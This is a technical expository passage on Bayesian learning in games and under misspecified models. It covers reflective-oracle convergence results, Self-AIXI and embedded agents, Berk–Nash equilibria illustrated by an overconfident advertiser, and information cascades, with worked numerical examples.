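Wyeth and colleagues use this class to prove two convergence results. In the first, players repeat a game with known payoffs and see every action. Each player uses ζ to predict every opponent and plays a best response. This satisfies the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, so play approaches that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues stated this result in 2016 without a full proof. They believed that each player had to know the others were Bayesian, but the later proof does not require that knowledge.

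For example, Ann and Bob can learn to play matching pennies. If they care almost entirely about the current round, each eventually shows heads with probability close to one half. The randomness comes from the oracle, whose output determines their moves once they are indifferent between heads and tails.

Bayesian players who don't know the game can fail even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann and Bob play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. Ann wins when the coins match. She repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails forever, while Bob always shows heads, so Ann wins two rounds in three. Ann could win every round by always showing heads, and Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of her pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior that favors their current policy, so neither tries another policy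 and discovers the mistake.

The second result replaces Bayes-optimal play with Thompson sampling. Each player's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with the shared oracle can produce. These include every computable game played against any opponents from the class, so the players don't need to know that other players exist. A Thompson sampler over these hypotheses is also in the class, provided that the prior weights sum to one and a program with the oracle can compute them. The earlier theorem on Thompson sampling then applies to each player.

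| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Game | A repeated game with known payoffs | Any computable game, which may never repeat |
| How players choose | Best response to their beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| What they know at the start | Their own payoffs and that they will see every action | Neither the rules nor how many others are playing |
| What happens in the long run | Play stays close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium | Each player's chance of being within ε of a best response approaches one |

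The second result covers many more games but is weaker in some ways. Like any guarantee of optimality in mean, it allows mistakes as long as they become increasingly unlikely, and it does not account for irreversible mistakes already made. Players also typically do not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so they may respond poorly if someone makes one.

### Escaping the impossibility theorems

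Nachbar's theorem requires every randomizing strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart that uses only the strategy's more likely actions. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy in their class that has no such counterpart. All programs are numbered, and at step t the policy uses the oracle to check whether program t is more likely than not to output 1 on the current history. The policy outputs 0 if so and 1 if not. If program n is deterministic, the policy is certain to output something different from it at step n. Every deterministic policy in the class is some program n, so each one at some point takes an action that this policy gives probability zero.

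Bob can still use an evil twin of Ann's strategy, querying the oracle for her next move and playing the opposite. But if Ann is indifferent between her moves and chooses based on a random answer from the oracle, Bob gains nothing by querying it.

The escape from Foster and Young's theorem is more limited. Their proof relies on players almost never valuing two actions exactly equally. The oracle can produce such ties, because the mixture's precise probabilities depend partly on how the oracle completes programs that never stop. But the class covers only countably many possible opponents, so the theorem still applies if Bob's tastes come from a continuous range.

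### What the solution assumes

All the players must use the same reflective oracle, but many such oracles exist, and they can differ in how they break ties and how they complete programs that never stop. If Ann and Bob used different ones, Bob's policy might not be in Ann's class. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle as an assumption about people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

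This assumption partly supports Nachbar's claim that players' beliefs must already include some of the equilibrium. The oracle coordinates the players before the game begins by selecting one consistent set of answers to all their questions about one another. The assumption matters less if Ann's opponents are ordinary programs, because her class includes every computable policy whichever oracle she uses.

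No program can fully replace the oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that converges to the correct one. The program works through a list of all possible questions:

1. At stage k, it gives provisional answers to the first k questions, each a probability in steps of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers contradict the results.
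3. If they do not, it goes on to the next stage, where it adds a question and may adjust each earlier answer by at most half a step.
4. If every way of continuing leads to a contradiction, it goes back and tries other answers.

Each stage has only finitely many possible answers, so the program returns to it only finitely often. The answers eventually settle, but there is no general way to tell when they have. Players who acted on the provisional answers would have no guarantee of how accurate those answers were at any given time.

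The theorems also do not establish how quickly play approaches equilibrium. In the first result, the earlier bound on total prediction error still holds, but it may be very large if Bob's policy takes a long program to describe. The construction shows that consistent beliefs of this kind are possible, but it does not provide a practical way to build a player.

### Playing against a population

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed another approach, which changes the game so that a much simpler prior is enough. Each role has a large population of players, instead of one player who faces the same opponent forever. In every round, each player meets opponents drawn at random from the other populations. After each round, each player dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newcomer with no memories takes its place.

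In a large population, one player's actions have almost no effect on what future opponents have seen, so players have no reason to teach them. The populations can reach a steady state in which the mix of experiences stays constant even though each individual keeps learning. With γ = 0.99, players live for 100 rounds on average, and in the steady state about 37 per cent have played at least 100 rounds.

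In this steady state, each player faces a series of independent draws from the same distribution of opponents' actions. A prior over fixed frequencies is therefore correct, although it was false in ordinary matching pennies because Bob reacted to Ann. A player who assumes that future opponents will act like past ones can learn the best response. As lifetimes grow longer, nearly everyone has enough experience to learn it, and the steady states approach Nash equilibria of the single-round game.

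A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a steady state exists if each player's policy depends only on what that player has seen. But it is an open question whether populations that start elsewhere will reach one. The approach also doesn't help a player who faces the same few opponents repeatedly.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents discussed so far predict their environment but not their own behavior. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which also has beliefs about its own policy. It has one mixture ξ over environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture ζ over the policies it might be following. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming it will then act as ζ predicts.

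Self-AIXI avoids most of the work of planning because it only has to compare its immediate options, using its self-model ζ to predict its later actions. As the agent sees itself choosing the better option at each step, ζ learns to predict that it will keep doing so. Looking one step ahead, when the predicted later actions also come from looking one step ahead, amounts to looking two steps ahead. Repeating this process keeps extending the effective planning horizon.

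For this to work, ζ must cover the agent's own policy, which is a grain of truth problem with only one agent. Catt and colleagues assumed that this condition holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide a suitable class of policies.

But the agent may still have false beliefs about what it would do in situations it never enters. Suppose it can stay outside a room and get a reward of 0.6, or go in and press one of two buttons. It knows which button gives a reward of 1 and which gives nothing. If ζ assigns probability one half to the agent pressing each button, the agent expects a reward of only 0.5 from going in, so it stays outside. It would press the right button if it went in, but it never sees itself do so. Unless its experience elsewhere improves its model of itself, it continues to underestimate its competence.

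Catt and colleagues rule out such cases in their proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance. They assume that the agent's model of itself is not much worse after untried actions than after its usual ones. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this assumption fails for mixtures that weight all programs by length. An agent does not need this assumption if it explicitly plans further ahead as time goes on.

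### When an agent's own action is evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, combines them. Each hypothesis is a "universe" λ, which gives the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its observations. When the agent considers action a after history h, it updates its belief in each universe to

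w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / Σ w(κ | h) · κ(a | h)

where the sum runs over all universes κ. For an ordinary Bayesian agent, the probability of its own action cancels out. Here it can remain, because universes that make the action more likely may also contain different opponents. The paper calls agents that reason in this way embedded Bayesian agents.

Suppose such an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent gives probability 0.45 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.45 to one where both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two where they differ. It therefore thinks the other player has an even chance of cooperating. If it considers cooperating itself, that chance rises to 0.9, and if it considers defecting, it falls to 0.1. The expected rewards are

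- cooperating: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- defecting: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

so the agent cooperates. An ordinary Bayesian agent would put the other player's chance of cooperating at one half in either case. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

A prior that links the two players' behavior can also improve predictions. If both cooperate, the embedded agent's total prediction error, including errors about itself, is at most −ln 0.45, or 0.80 nats. With separate beliefs, the bound would be −ln(0.5 × 0.5), or 1.39 nats. If the players act differently, however, the embedded agent's bound is 3.00 nats, which is worse than with separate beliefs.

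An agent has reasons to expect its own policy to be linked to other players' policies. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, and two animals may share genes. A prior based on program length also favors similarity, because describing two copies of one program takes about half as many bits as describing two unrelated programs of the same length. If the agent's prior makes its own policy independent of its environment, it learns nothing new about other players from its own actions, and it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

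The difference between the two agents reflects a long-standing dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken, while causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. Defenders of causal decision theory argue that the other player's choice does not depend on the agent's, so defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that an exact copy will make the same choice, so the agent could never have gotten 3. Learning cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can agree on every probability of what will actually happen.

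### Subjective embedded equilibrium

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent treats its own action as evidence about the universe and acts optimally given its beliefs. It must also assign the correct probability to everything that actually happens, including its own actions. In the ε version, these probabilities may be off by up to ε for any event over the whole future.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that embedded agents converge to such equilibria in repeated games where players know their payoffs and see every action. For every ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, their policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem requires each agent's belief to contain a grain of truth about the actual universe, which includes the agent's own policy. The belief must also give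 positive probability to every finite history, because an agent cannot work out what an action would imply if it considers that action impossible. The paper constructs priors that meet the first condition in two ways. One extends reflective oracles to whole universes, and the other is a new method based on a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can use the predictor itself.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how agents might reach such an equilibrium. Two identical agents play repeatedly without knowing that they are copies, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives some prior probability α to the other having the same policy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a list. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player is a copy and 1 less if not, so each agent cooperates when it thinks the probability that the other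 is a copy is above one half.

Suppose both agents start by defecting. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the list would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who also defects. By Bayes' rule, each agent's probability that the other is its copy is α/[α + (1 − α) · m]. The table uses example values of m that fall towards 0.1.

| Rounds in which both defected | m | Belief in a copy if α is 0.20 | Belief in a copy if α is 0.05 |
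|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Limit | 0.1 | Not reached | 0.34 |

With α = 0.20, both agents switch to cooperation in the fourth round and continue forever, since each further match strengthens their belief that they are copies. With α = 0.05, they defect forever. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, and the prior determines which one occurs.

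When the agents are certain to cooperate, their beliefs about defection are off-path. The paper defines these beliefs by taking the limit as the probability of defection goes to zero. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1 − δ to mutual cooperation and δ to mutual defection. However small δ is, the agent believes that if it defects, the other will too, so it cooperates. If it instead assigns probability δ to defecting alone, it believes that the other would cooperate anyway, so it defects. As δ goes to zero, both beliefs converge to certain mutual cooperation, but the agent still cooperates under the first and defects under the second.

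An embedded agent can therefore be permanently wrong about how similar others are. Suppose α is 0.6 and the other player cooperates in every round, whatever the agent does. The agent cooperates from the start and takes every matching move as further evidence that the other player is a copy of itself. It earns 2 per round when it could earn 3 by defecting, and because it never defects, it never finds out that the other player would still cooperate.

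If all the agents share the same beliefs about the universe, play also approaches that of an ε-embedded equilibrium, in which the agents agree on what each departure would imply. This agreement makes their beliefs consistent with one another but does not test them.

The distinction between embedded and ordinary agents largely disappears when the rules of the game are unknown. An ordinary Bayesian agent can then include the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. It may cooperate with its twin because it believes, falsely, that its choice causes its twin's choice. The paper shows that the two kinds of agent have the same possible subjective equilibria in this setting.

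Those equilibria also rule out very little. For any game with unknown rewards and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For instance, an agent may believe that departing from its policy in any way would be disastrous, as under the dogmatic prior. An agent whose prior includes agents like itself still needs to explore, and adapting methods such as Thompson sampling to embedded agents remains an open problem.

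## When no hypothesis the agent holds is true

With a reflective oracle, an agent's hypotheses can cover its whole environment, including other agents as complex as itself, but an agent that runs on a real computer has no reflective oracle. In *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain why such an agent will usually be misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is the true environment. The agent is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to contain an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. Even an agent that knew the true laws of physics could work out only some of their consequences, but a Bayesian hypothesis must give a definite probability to every observation.

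For an agent that uses Bayes' rule, a version of the earlier bound on total prediction error holds even when every hypothesis is false. If we score a forecaster by adding up −ln of the probability it gave to each actual observation, the mixture's total is at most ln(1/w(ν)) worse than that of any hypothesis ν, true or false. The agent therefore predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but that hypothesis may predict poorly. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent's belief may also oscillate forever, and that its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be badly wrong.

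### Where a passive observer's belief settles

Robert Berk proved the basic result in 1966. Suppose an observer receives independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each hypothesis describes independent draws from some other distribution. Under mild conditions, the observer's belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the measure used earlier for forecast error.

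Each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses. By the law of large numbers, the average change approaches the difference between the hypotheses' divergences from the true environment, so the odds in favor of the closer hypothesis grow exponentially.

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of an observer who watches flips of a fair coin but considers only the biases 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The observer becomes certain of 0.6, the closest of the four to the true bias. The divergence between the fair coin and 0.6 is 0.020 nats, compared with 0.087 for 0.3, the next closest, so after 100 flips the odds typically favor 0.6 over 0.3 by about 800 to one.

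The hypothesis with the smallest divergence need not be the numerically closest to the truth, or the most useful. Suppose an accident happens in 10 per cent of periods, and the observer considers only 1 per cent and 30 per cent. The divergence is 0.145 for 1 per cent and 0.116 for 30 per cent, so the observer comes to believe 30 per cent, because the accidents that happen are too improbable under the 1 per cent hypothesis. If insurance against a loss of 1 costs 0.2, the observer buys it and is worse off by 0.1 per period on average than without it. An observer who believed the 1 per cent hypothesis, which is also false, would correctly decline.

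If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the observer considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. Ten more heads than tails, an ordinary lead after 100 flips, makes the observer nearly certain of 0.75, with odds of 59,049 to one. The lead reverses infinitely often, so the observer keeps swinging between near certainty of one false hypothesis and of the other.

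### An overconfident advertiser

When an agent acts, the divergence D(θ, a) of a hypothesis θ also depends on the action a. If the agent takes each action with long-run frequency σ(a), the best-fitting hypotheses minimize Σ σ(a) · D(θ, a). A change in behavior can therefore change which false hypothesis fits best, and the new belief can change behavior again. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of this process.

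*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies the loop between learning and acting for an agent that overestimates its own ability, never revises that belief, and learns about something else. For example, a manager who overestimates their own ability may expect too much of a team, blame the teammates when results fall short, take over more of their work, and make the results worse.

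The advertiser from the linear example can make the same mistake. As before, average sales are 10 + 10x at input x, and the advertiser sets x equal to its estimate of the slope. But now suppose it is certain that the intercept is 26, so it overestimates sales at a neutral level of effort and learns only about the slope. Inputs and slopes can range from 0 to 20.

If the advertiser stays at x for a long time, it will settle on the slope b that explains its average sales:

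26 + bx = 10 + 10x, so b = 10 − 16/x

Suppose it starts at 5 and changes its input only after each estimate has settled.

| Input, equal to the current slope estimate | Predicted sales | Actual average sales | Slope that explains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 60 | 6.8 |
| 6.8 | 72.2 | 78 | 7.65 |
| 7.65 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 7.91 |
| 7.91 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 7.98 |
| 8 | 90 | 90 | 8 |

The estimates tend to 8, the false equilibrium with intercept 26 described earlier. More data only make the advertiser surer of the wrong slope. After 1,000 observations at x = 8, the standard deviation of its belief about the slope is about 0.004, but its estimate is off by 2. The advertiser that was also unsure of the intercept stayed uncertain about the slope.

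Learning improved the estimate in this case because the advertiser started too low. If it starts with the correct slope of 10, it expects sales of 126, gets 110, and lowers its estimate to 8.4. The estimate would stay there if the advertiser could not change its input. But it reduces its input to 8.4, again sells less than it expected, and keeps lowering its estimate towards 8. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating, because the agent's response to what it has learned takes its belief further from the truth.

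The equation also has a solution at 2, where predicted and actual sales are both 30, but this equilibrium is unstable. A small change in x changes the inferred slope by 16/x² times as much, a factor of 1/4 at x = 8 and 4 at x = 2. An advertiser that starts at 2.1 moves to 2.38, 3.28 and 5.12, and then toward 8. One that starts at 1.9 moves to 1.58 and then to the lower limit of 0. The directions are the same if the advertiser revises its input after every sale, because at an estimate of b, average sales exceed the prediction by −(b − 2)(b − 8), which is positive between 2 and 8 and negative outside that range.

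An input of 0 is also an equilibrium, but a much worse one. The advertiser predicts sales of 26 and gets 10. The slope has no effect on sales at that input, so all the advertiser's hypotheses are equally wrong, and Bayes' rule leaves its belief unchanged.

### How much harm a false model does

The damage depends on the direction of the error and on how costly wrong actions are. In another of Heidhues and colleagues' examples, output is the agent's ability plus an outside factor, minus a loss that grows with the distance between the agent's action and that factor. Suppose the loss is k per unit of distance, with k below 1, and the agent overrates its ability by 1. If it underrates the factor by e, it predicts output 1 − e above the best possible level, while actual output is ke below that level. These match when

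e = 1/(1 − k)

When k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent's error about the factor grows from 2 to 10, and its loss per period grows from 1 to 9. The more it matters to act correctly, the further the agent ends up from the correct action. An agent that underrates its ability by 1 overrates the factor by only 1/(1 + k) and loses less than 1 per period for any k, because its mistaken actions lower its output, which reduces its excessive optimism about the factor.

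A false belief is harmless if another belief can fully compensate for it. If output depends only on effort and the team's total ability, a manager who overrates themselves and underrates a teammate can still learn the correct total, and will then choose the best level of effort. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) finds something similar for agents affected by their neighbors in a network. Agents that treat this influence as a fixed background level can still reach the Nash equilibrium, because the influence is constant in a steady state, but agents that attribute it to only some of their relevant neighbors generally do not.

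Experiments give mixed support for self-defeating learning. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* found that overconfident subjects formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and that letting them experiment sometimes made this worse. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) found the low beliefs the theory predicts, but no evidence that learning caused them.

### Whether beliefs and actions settle

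Esponda and Pouzo show that if a misspecified agent's actions converge, they must converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But the actions may never converge, as in Yaw Nyarko's 1991 example of a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales at price p are 42 − 4p, which gives 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller considers only demand lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between −3.5 and −3.

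While the seller charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3p. This line predicts that the seller would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the seller raises the price to 10. It then earns only 20. If it stayed at 10 for long, every line that fitted its data would predict more revenue at 2, so the seller can't settle permanently on either price.

The share of time at each price does converge, with the seller charging 10 in one period out of 36. At that frequency the best fit is 40 − (10/3)p, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price. The seller therefore sees no reason to prefer either, although one actually earns 48 more than the other. Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto developed the method behind this calculation in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), which also gives examples where even these shares never converge.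 *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) constructs another example with three actions, in which the agent has a correct hypothesis about each action but none that is correct about all three.

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) narrows down the actions that learning can converge to when the agent has finitely many actions. An equilibrium is uniformly strict if its action is the only best choice under every belief over the hypotheses that best fit the data the action produces. Learning converges to such an action with probability as close to one as desired if the prior is concentrated enough near those hypotheses. No other action has this property. If the agent thinks that its actions do not affect outcomes, learning has a positive chance of converging to each uniformly strict equilibrium from any prior that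 covers all the hypotheses.

For continuous actions, Heidhues and colleagues (2018) prove that the overconfident agent converges with probability one, but they assume a single equilibrium. The advertiser has three, so this theorem does not cover it. *Convergence in models of misspecified learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2021) proves convergence for a class of problems where a single number summarizes the agent's belief.

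Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, analyze a case with the same pattern of equilibria as the advertiser's. A school that overrates a student's ability blames disappointing results on a low return to effort. It then assesses the student less carefully, which weakens the student's incentive to work. There can be two stable equilibria, one with a small error and one with a large error, and an unstable equilibrium between them. Echenique and Li prove that learning reaches each stable equilibrium with positive probability and the unstable one with probability zero.

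A very small misspecification can produce a large error. Esponda and Pouzo describe work by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii on an agent that tests its own ability and puts less effort into the tests as it becomes more certain. Suppose the chance of good news is 0.31 plus effort times ability, but the agent thinks the constant is 0.30. Ability is either 0.2 or 0.4, and the truth is 0.2. If the agent is nearly certain of this, its effort falls. At an effort of 0.05, the true chance of good news is 0.32, which is exactly what the agent expects if its ability is 0.4. The data then shift its belief toward 0.4. If it becomes nearly certain of 0.4, its effort falls again, but the data still favor 0.4. The agent therefore ends up certain that its ability is 0.4, whether the truth is 0.2 or 0.4.

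### Explanations that fit equally well

Berk's theorem does not determine how belief is divided among hypotheses that fit equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, answers this question for a continuum of hypotheses and a smooth prior. In Jin's example, a worker tries to explain a disappointing career by her ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The divergence of each explanation is

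D(q, c) = ½ · q² · [(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

where d is a constant between 0 and 1. The fit is perfect if q = 0, whatever the circumstances. It is also perfect if q and c both equal d, so that bad circumstances exactly cancel out her ability.

After t observations, the explanations that remain credible are roughly those with a divergence below 1/t. They form a strip near q = 0 whose width shrinks as 1/√t, and a patch around the point (d, d) whose area shrinks as 1/t. The odds of the explanation at (d, d) relative to the one at q = 0 therefore fall as 1/√t, so a hundred times more data reduces them to a tenth. The worker comes to blame her ability, even though both explanations fit the data equally well.

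Jin calls the powers of t here, 1/2 and 1, local learning coefficients. An explanation has a lower coefficient if it requires fewer coincidences, or if an approximate match fits almost as well as an exact one. Belief concentrates on the explanations with the lowest coefficient.

Jin defines a singular equilibrium as an action that is optimal under some belief in these favored explanations, and proves that the agent can settle only on such an action. This rules out some Berk–Nash equilibria that rest on contrived beliefs about untried actions. If no singular equilibrium exists, the agent's actions cycle. Cycling can happen even if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but the set of true hypotheses for which it happens has probability zero under the agent's prior.

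### Noticing a bad fit

An agent could compare its predictions with its results and change its model when they disagree. This would help the advertiser at an input of 0, where it predicts sales of 26 and gets 10, but not at an input of 8, where its prediction matches the result. Heidhues and colleagues prove that once the agent's beliefs and actions settle at the unique equilibrium in their model, the errors it infers have exactly the distribution it expects, so it would find no disagreement even with unlimited data.

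Forcing the agent to vary its actions can expose the mistake. At x = 9, the advertiser predicts sales of 98 but averages 100. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so 16 periods at x = 9 would be enough to reveal the difference. But if the advertiser remains certain of the intercept, it can respond only by changing the slope. If it must alternate between x = 8 and x = 12, it settles on a slope of 8.46 and predicts sales of 93.7 and 127.5, while the actual averages are 90 and 130. Esponda and Pouzo point out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) that, in general, persistent experimentation does not stop a misspecified agent's beliefs from being wrong or from depending on its actions.

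The agent therefore needs an alternative model, and the choice between models can go wrong in the same way. At x = 8, a model with the true intercept of 10 fits average sales no better than the false one. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), Cuimin Ba studies agents that can switch models and finds that overconfidence, which does more harm than underconfidence, is also more stable.

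An agent can instead act cautiously because it suspects that all its models are wrong. One way is to value each action at its worst case over all distributions p, with a penalty for distance from the agent's model q:

value = the minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + D(p, q)]

where D is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. A certain payoff of 0.5 is still worth 0.5, but a fair coin flip for 1 or 0 is worth only 0.38.

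*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) applies criteria of this kind to games. Players are willing to randomize when their actions tie in expected payoff, but caution can break these ties, so a Nash equilibrium is no longer always self-confirming. Formenti proves that self-confirming equilibria still exist if the measure of distance is continuous, and that there are fewer of them when players get better feedback. These results describe steady states and do not show that learning leads to one.

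### Adding hypotheses later

A standard Bayesian agent cannot learn a hypothesis that someone thinks of later, because that hypothesis has zero prior weight. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded Bayesianism" that allows new hypotheses to be added. In one version, the agent gives a new hypothesis any probability p and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1 − p. In another, the agent keeps a "catch-all" hypothesis for everything nobody has formulated yet, and takes the new hypothesis's prior weight from it.

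But *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) shows that none of their versions guarantees correct forecasts, even after the true hypothesis has joined the list. Forecasts can stay wrong because there are always more hypotheses that fit the past but fail in the future. Suppose a lamp lights at every press, and the agent's list includes the hypothesis that it always will. Before each press, someone proposes a new hypothesis that the lamp has always lit so far but will fail this time. If the agent gives each new hypothesis a probability of one half, it will give the lamp an even chance of lighting at every press.

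De Heide's "forward-looking" version limits new hypotheses in two ways. Their prior weights must come from a fixed reserve, so they cannot all be large. The agent also treats a new hypothesis as if it had made the agent's own predictions about old evidence, so a perfect fit to the past does not raise its weight. In the lamp example, the proposals get smaller and smaller weights, and the forecasts become correct. The guarantee holds for any true hypothesis that eventually joins the list. The drawback is that a theory that really does explain old puzzles gains no weight for doing so, and can gain weight only by predicting new data well.

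A new hypothesis can also help an acting agent by changing what the agent does. Suppose the advertiser, after a long time at 8, gives the true line a probability of 10 per cent. Its average slope estimate rises to 8.2, so it raises its input to 8.2, where the two lines differ by 0.4. Each sale then gives an average of 0.08 nats of evidence for the true line. As the true line's probability rises, the input moves towards 10 and the evidence grows stronger. This requires someone to propose the true line, and open-minded Bayesianism does not explain where new hypotheses come from.

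### Selecting agents by their rewards

If agents with different models compete, and those that earn more become more common, selection might remove false models that individual learning cannot correct. The overconfident advertiser earns 58 where a well-informed one earns 60, so selection would work against it. In games, however, an agent with a false model can earn more than one with a true model, because the false model changes how opponents behave.

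*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) describes false models that resemble an "illusion of control", in which agents think the outcome depends only on their own actions. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both have correct models, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm thinks the price is c − q/2, where q is its own output and c is a number it learns from data. Its rival has a correct model and responds to q by producing (12 − q)/2, so the price really is 6 − q/2. The misspecified firm learns that c is 6, produces 6 and earns 18, as it expects, while its rival earns 9.

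If demand doubles, so that the price is 24 minus total output, the firm learns that c is 12 and produces 12, which is again the most profitable output to commit to. A firm with a fixed false belief could not adjust this way. He and Libgober prove that, in some environments, a false model can displace the correct one only if it lets its holders learn from data. A false model may also do badly while it is rare but well once it is common, because its holders then mostly meet each other and so learn from different data.

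## When evidence comes through others or responds to the prediction

Agents whose hypotheses include the truth can still stop learning if their evidence consists of other agents' choices. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied this problem with models in which people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) survey this work in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. In their standard example, either A or B is the better option, with equal probability. Each person receives a private signal about which is better, and the signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Nobody's payoff depends on what others choose, so unlike players in a repeated game, nobody has a reason to mislead or teach others.

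### How a herd forms

Ann chooses first and follows her signal, so Bob can infer it from her choice. If Bob's signal conflicts with hers, the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose people in this position follow their own signal. Then Bob's choice reveals his signal too, so Carol knows both.

If Ann and Bob both chose A, the odds in favor of A are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. A contrary signal would only reduce them to 2.3 to 1, so Carol chooses A whatever her own signal is. Dan therefore learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he also chooses A, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade.

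If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals cancel out and Carol and Dan start afresh. A cascade begins as soon as one option leads by two, so the sequence A, B, B is not enough. Each fresh pair of signals is right twice with probability 0.49 and wrong twice with probability 0.09. The chance that the herd settles on the worse option is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5 per cent

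By the time ten people have chosen, the chance that a cascade has begun is 98.7 per cent. If people toss a coin when the evidence is even, the herd is wrong 24.7 per cent of the time, because Bob's choice no longer reliably reveals his signal. If 101 people could all see one another's signals, the majority signal would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Everyone in the herd reasons soundly. Each person who relies on the earlier choices gives A an 84.5 per cent probability of being better, which matches how often the favored option is better across many such herds. They also correctly predict that everyone else will choose A. But in a cascade people would choose A whether or not it was better, so further choices do not change that probability, just as pressing the left button never provided any information about the right one.

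Better information can make the outcome worse. If Ann's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, Bob does best to copy her, as does everyone after him, so the herd is wrong 29 per cent of the time. But a herd is easy to disturb. If one public signal as accurate as a private one points against A, A's lead falls to one, and the next person follows their own signal again.

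### What restores learning

Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that people eventually settle on the better option if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. Suppose a signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if A is better and 2 − 2s if B is better. When the odds favor A by 5.4 to 1, a signal below 0.155 is strong enough to outweigh them. Such a signal occurs 29 per cent of the time if B is better and 2.4 per cent of the time if A is better. Each further choice of A is therefore some evidence for A, and a herd that has formed on the wrong option eventually breaks up.

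If the densities are 1/2 + s and 3/2 − s instead, no signal is stronger than 3 to 1, and people can stay with the worse option forever. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish a case where extremely strong signals are very rare from one where signal strength has a fixed limit. Even when signal strength has no limit, learning can be very slow, and it stops altogether if every signal costs at least some small amount to obtain.

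A finer range of options can also help, because a person's choice then reveals more about their confidence. Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1, and people want to choose a number close to it. With only 0 and 1 available, the herd's root-mean-square error is 0.39. Adding 1/2 raises the error to 0.5, because everyone, including Ann, takes the safe middle option and reveals nothing. With five evenly spaced options, the error falls below 0.2.

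Another remedy is a steady supply of people who cannot see others' choices, since their own choices always reveal their signals. Seeing a random sample of earlier choices does not solve the problem, because even a sample can outweigh a person's own signal.

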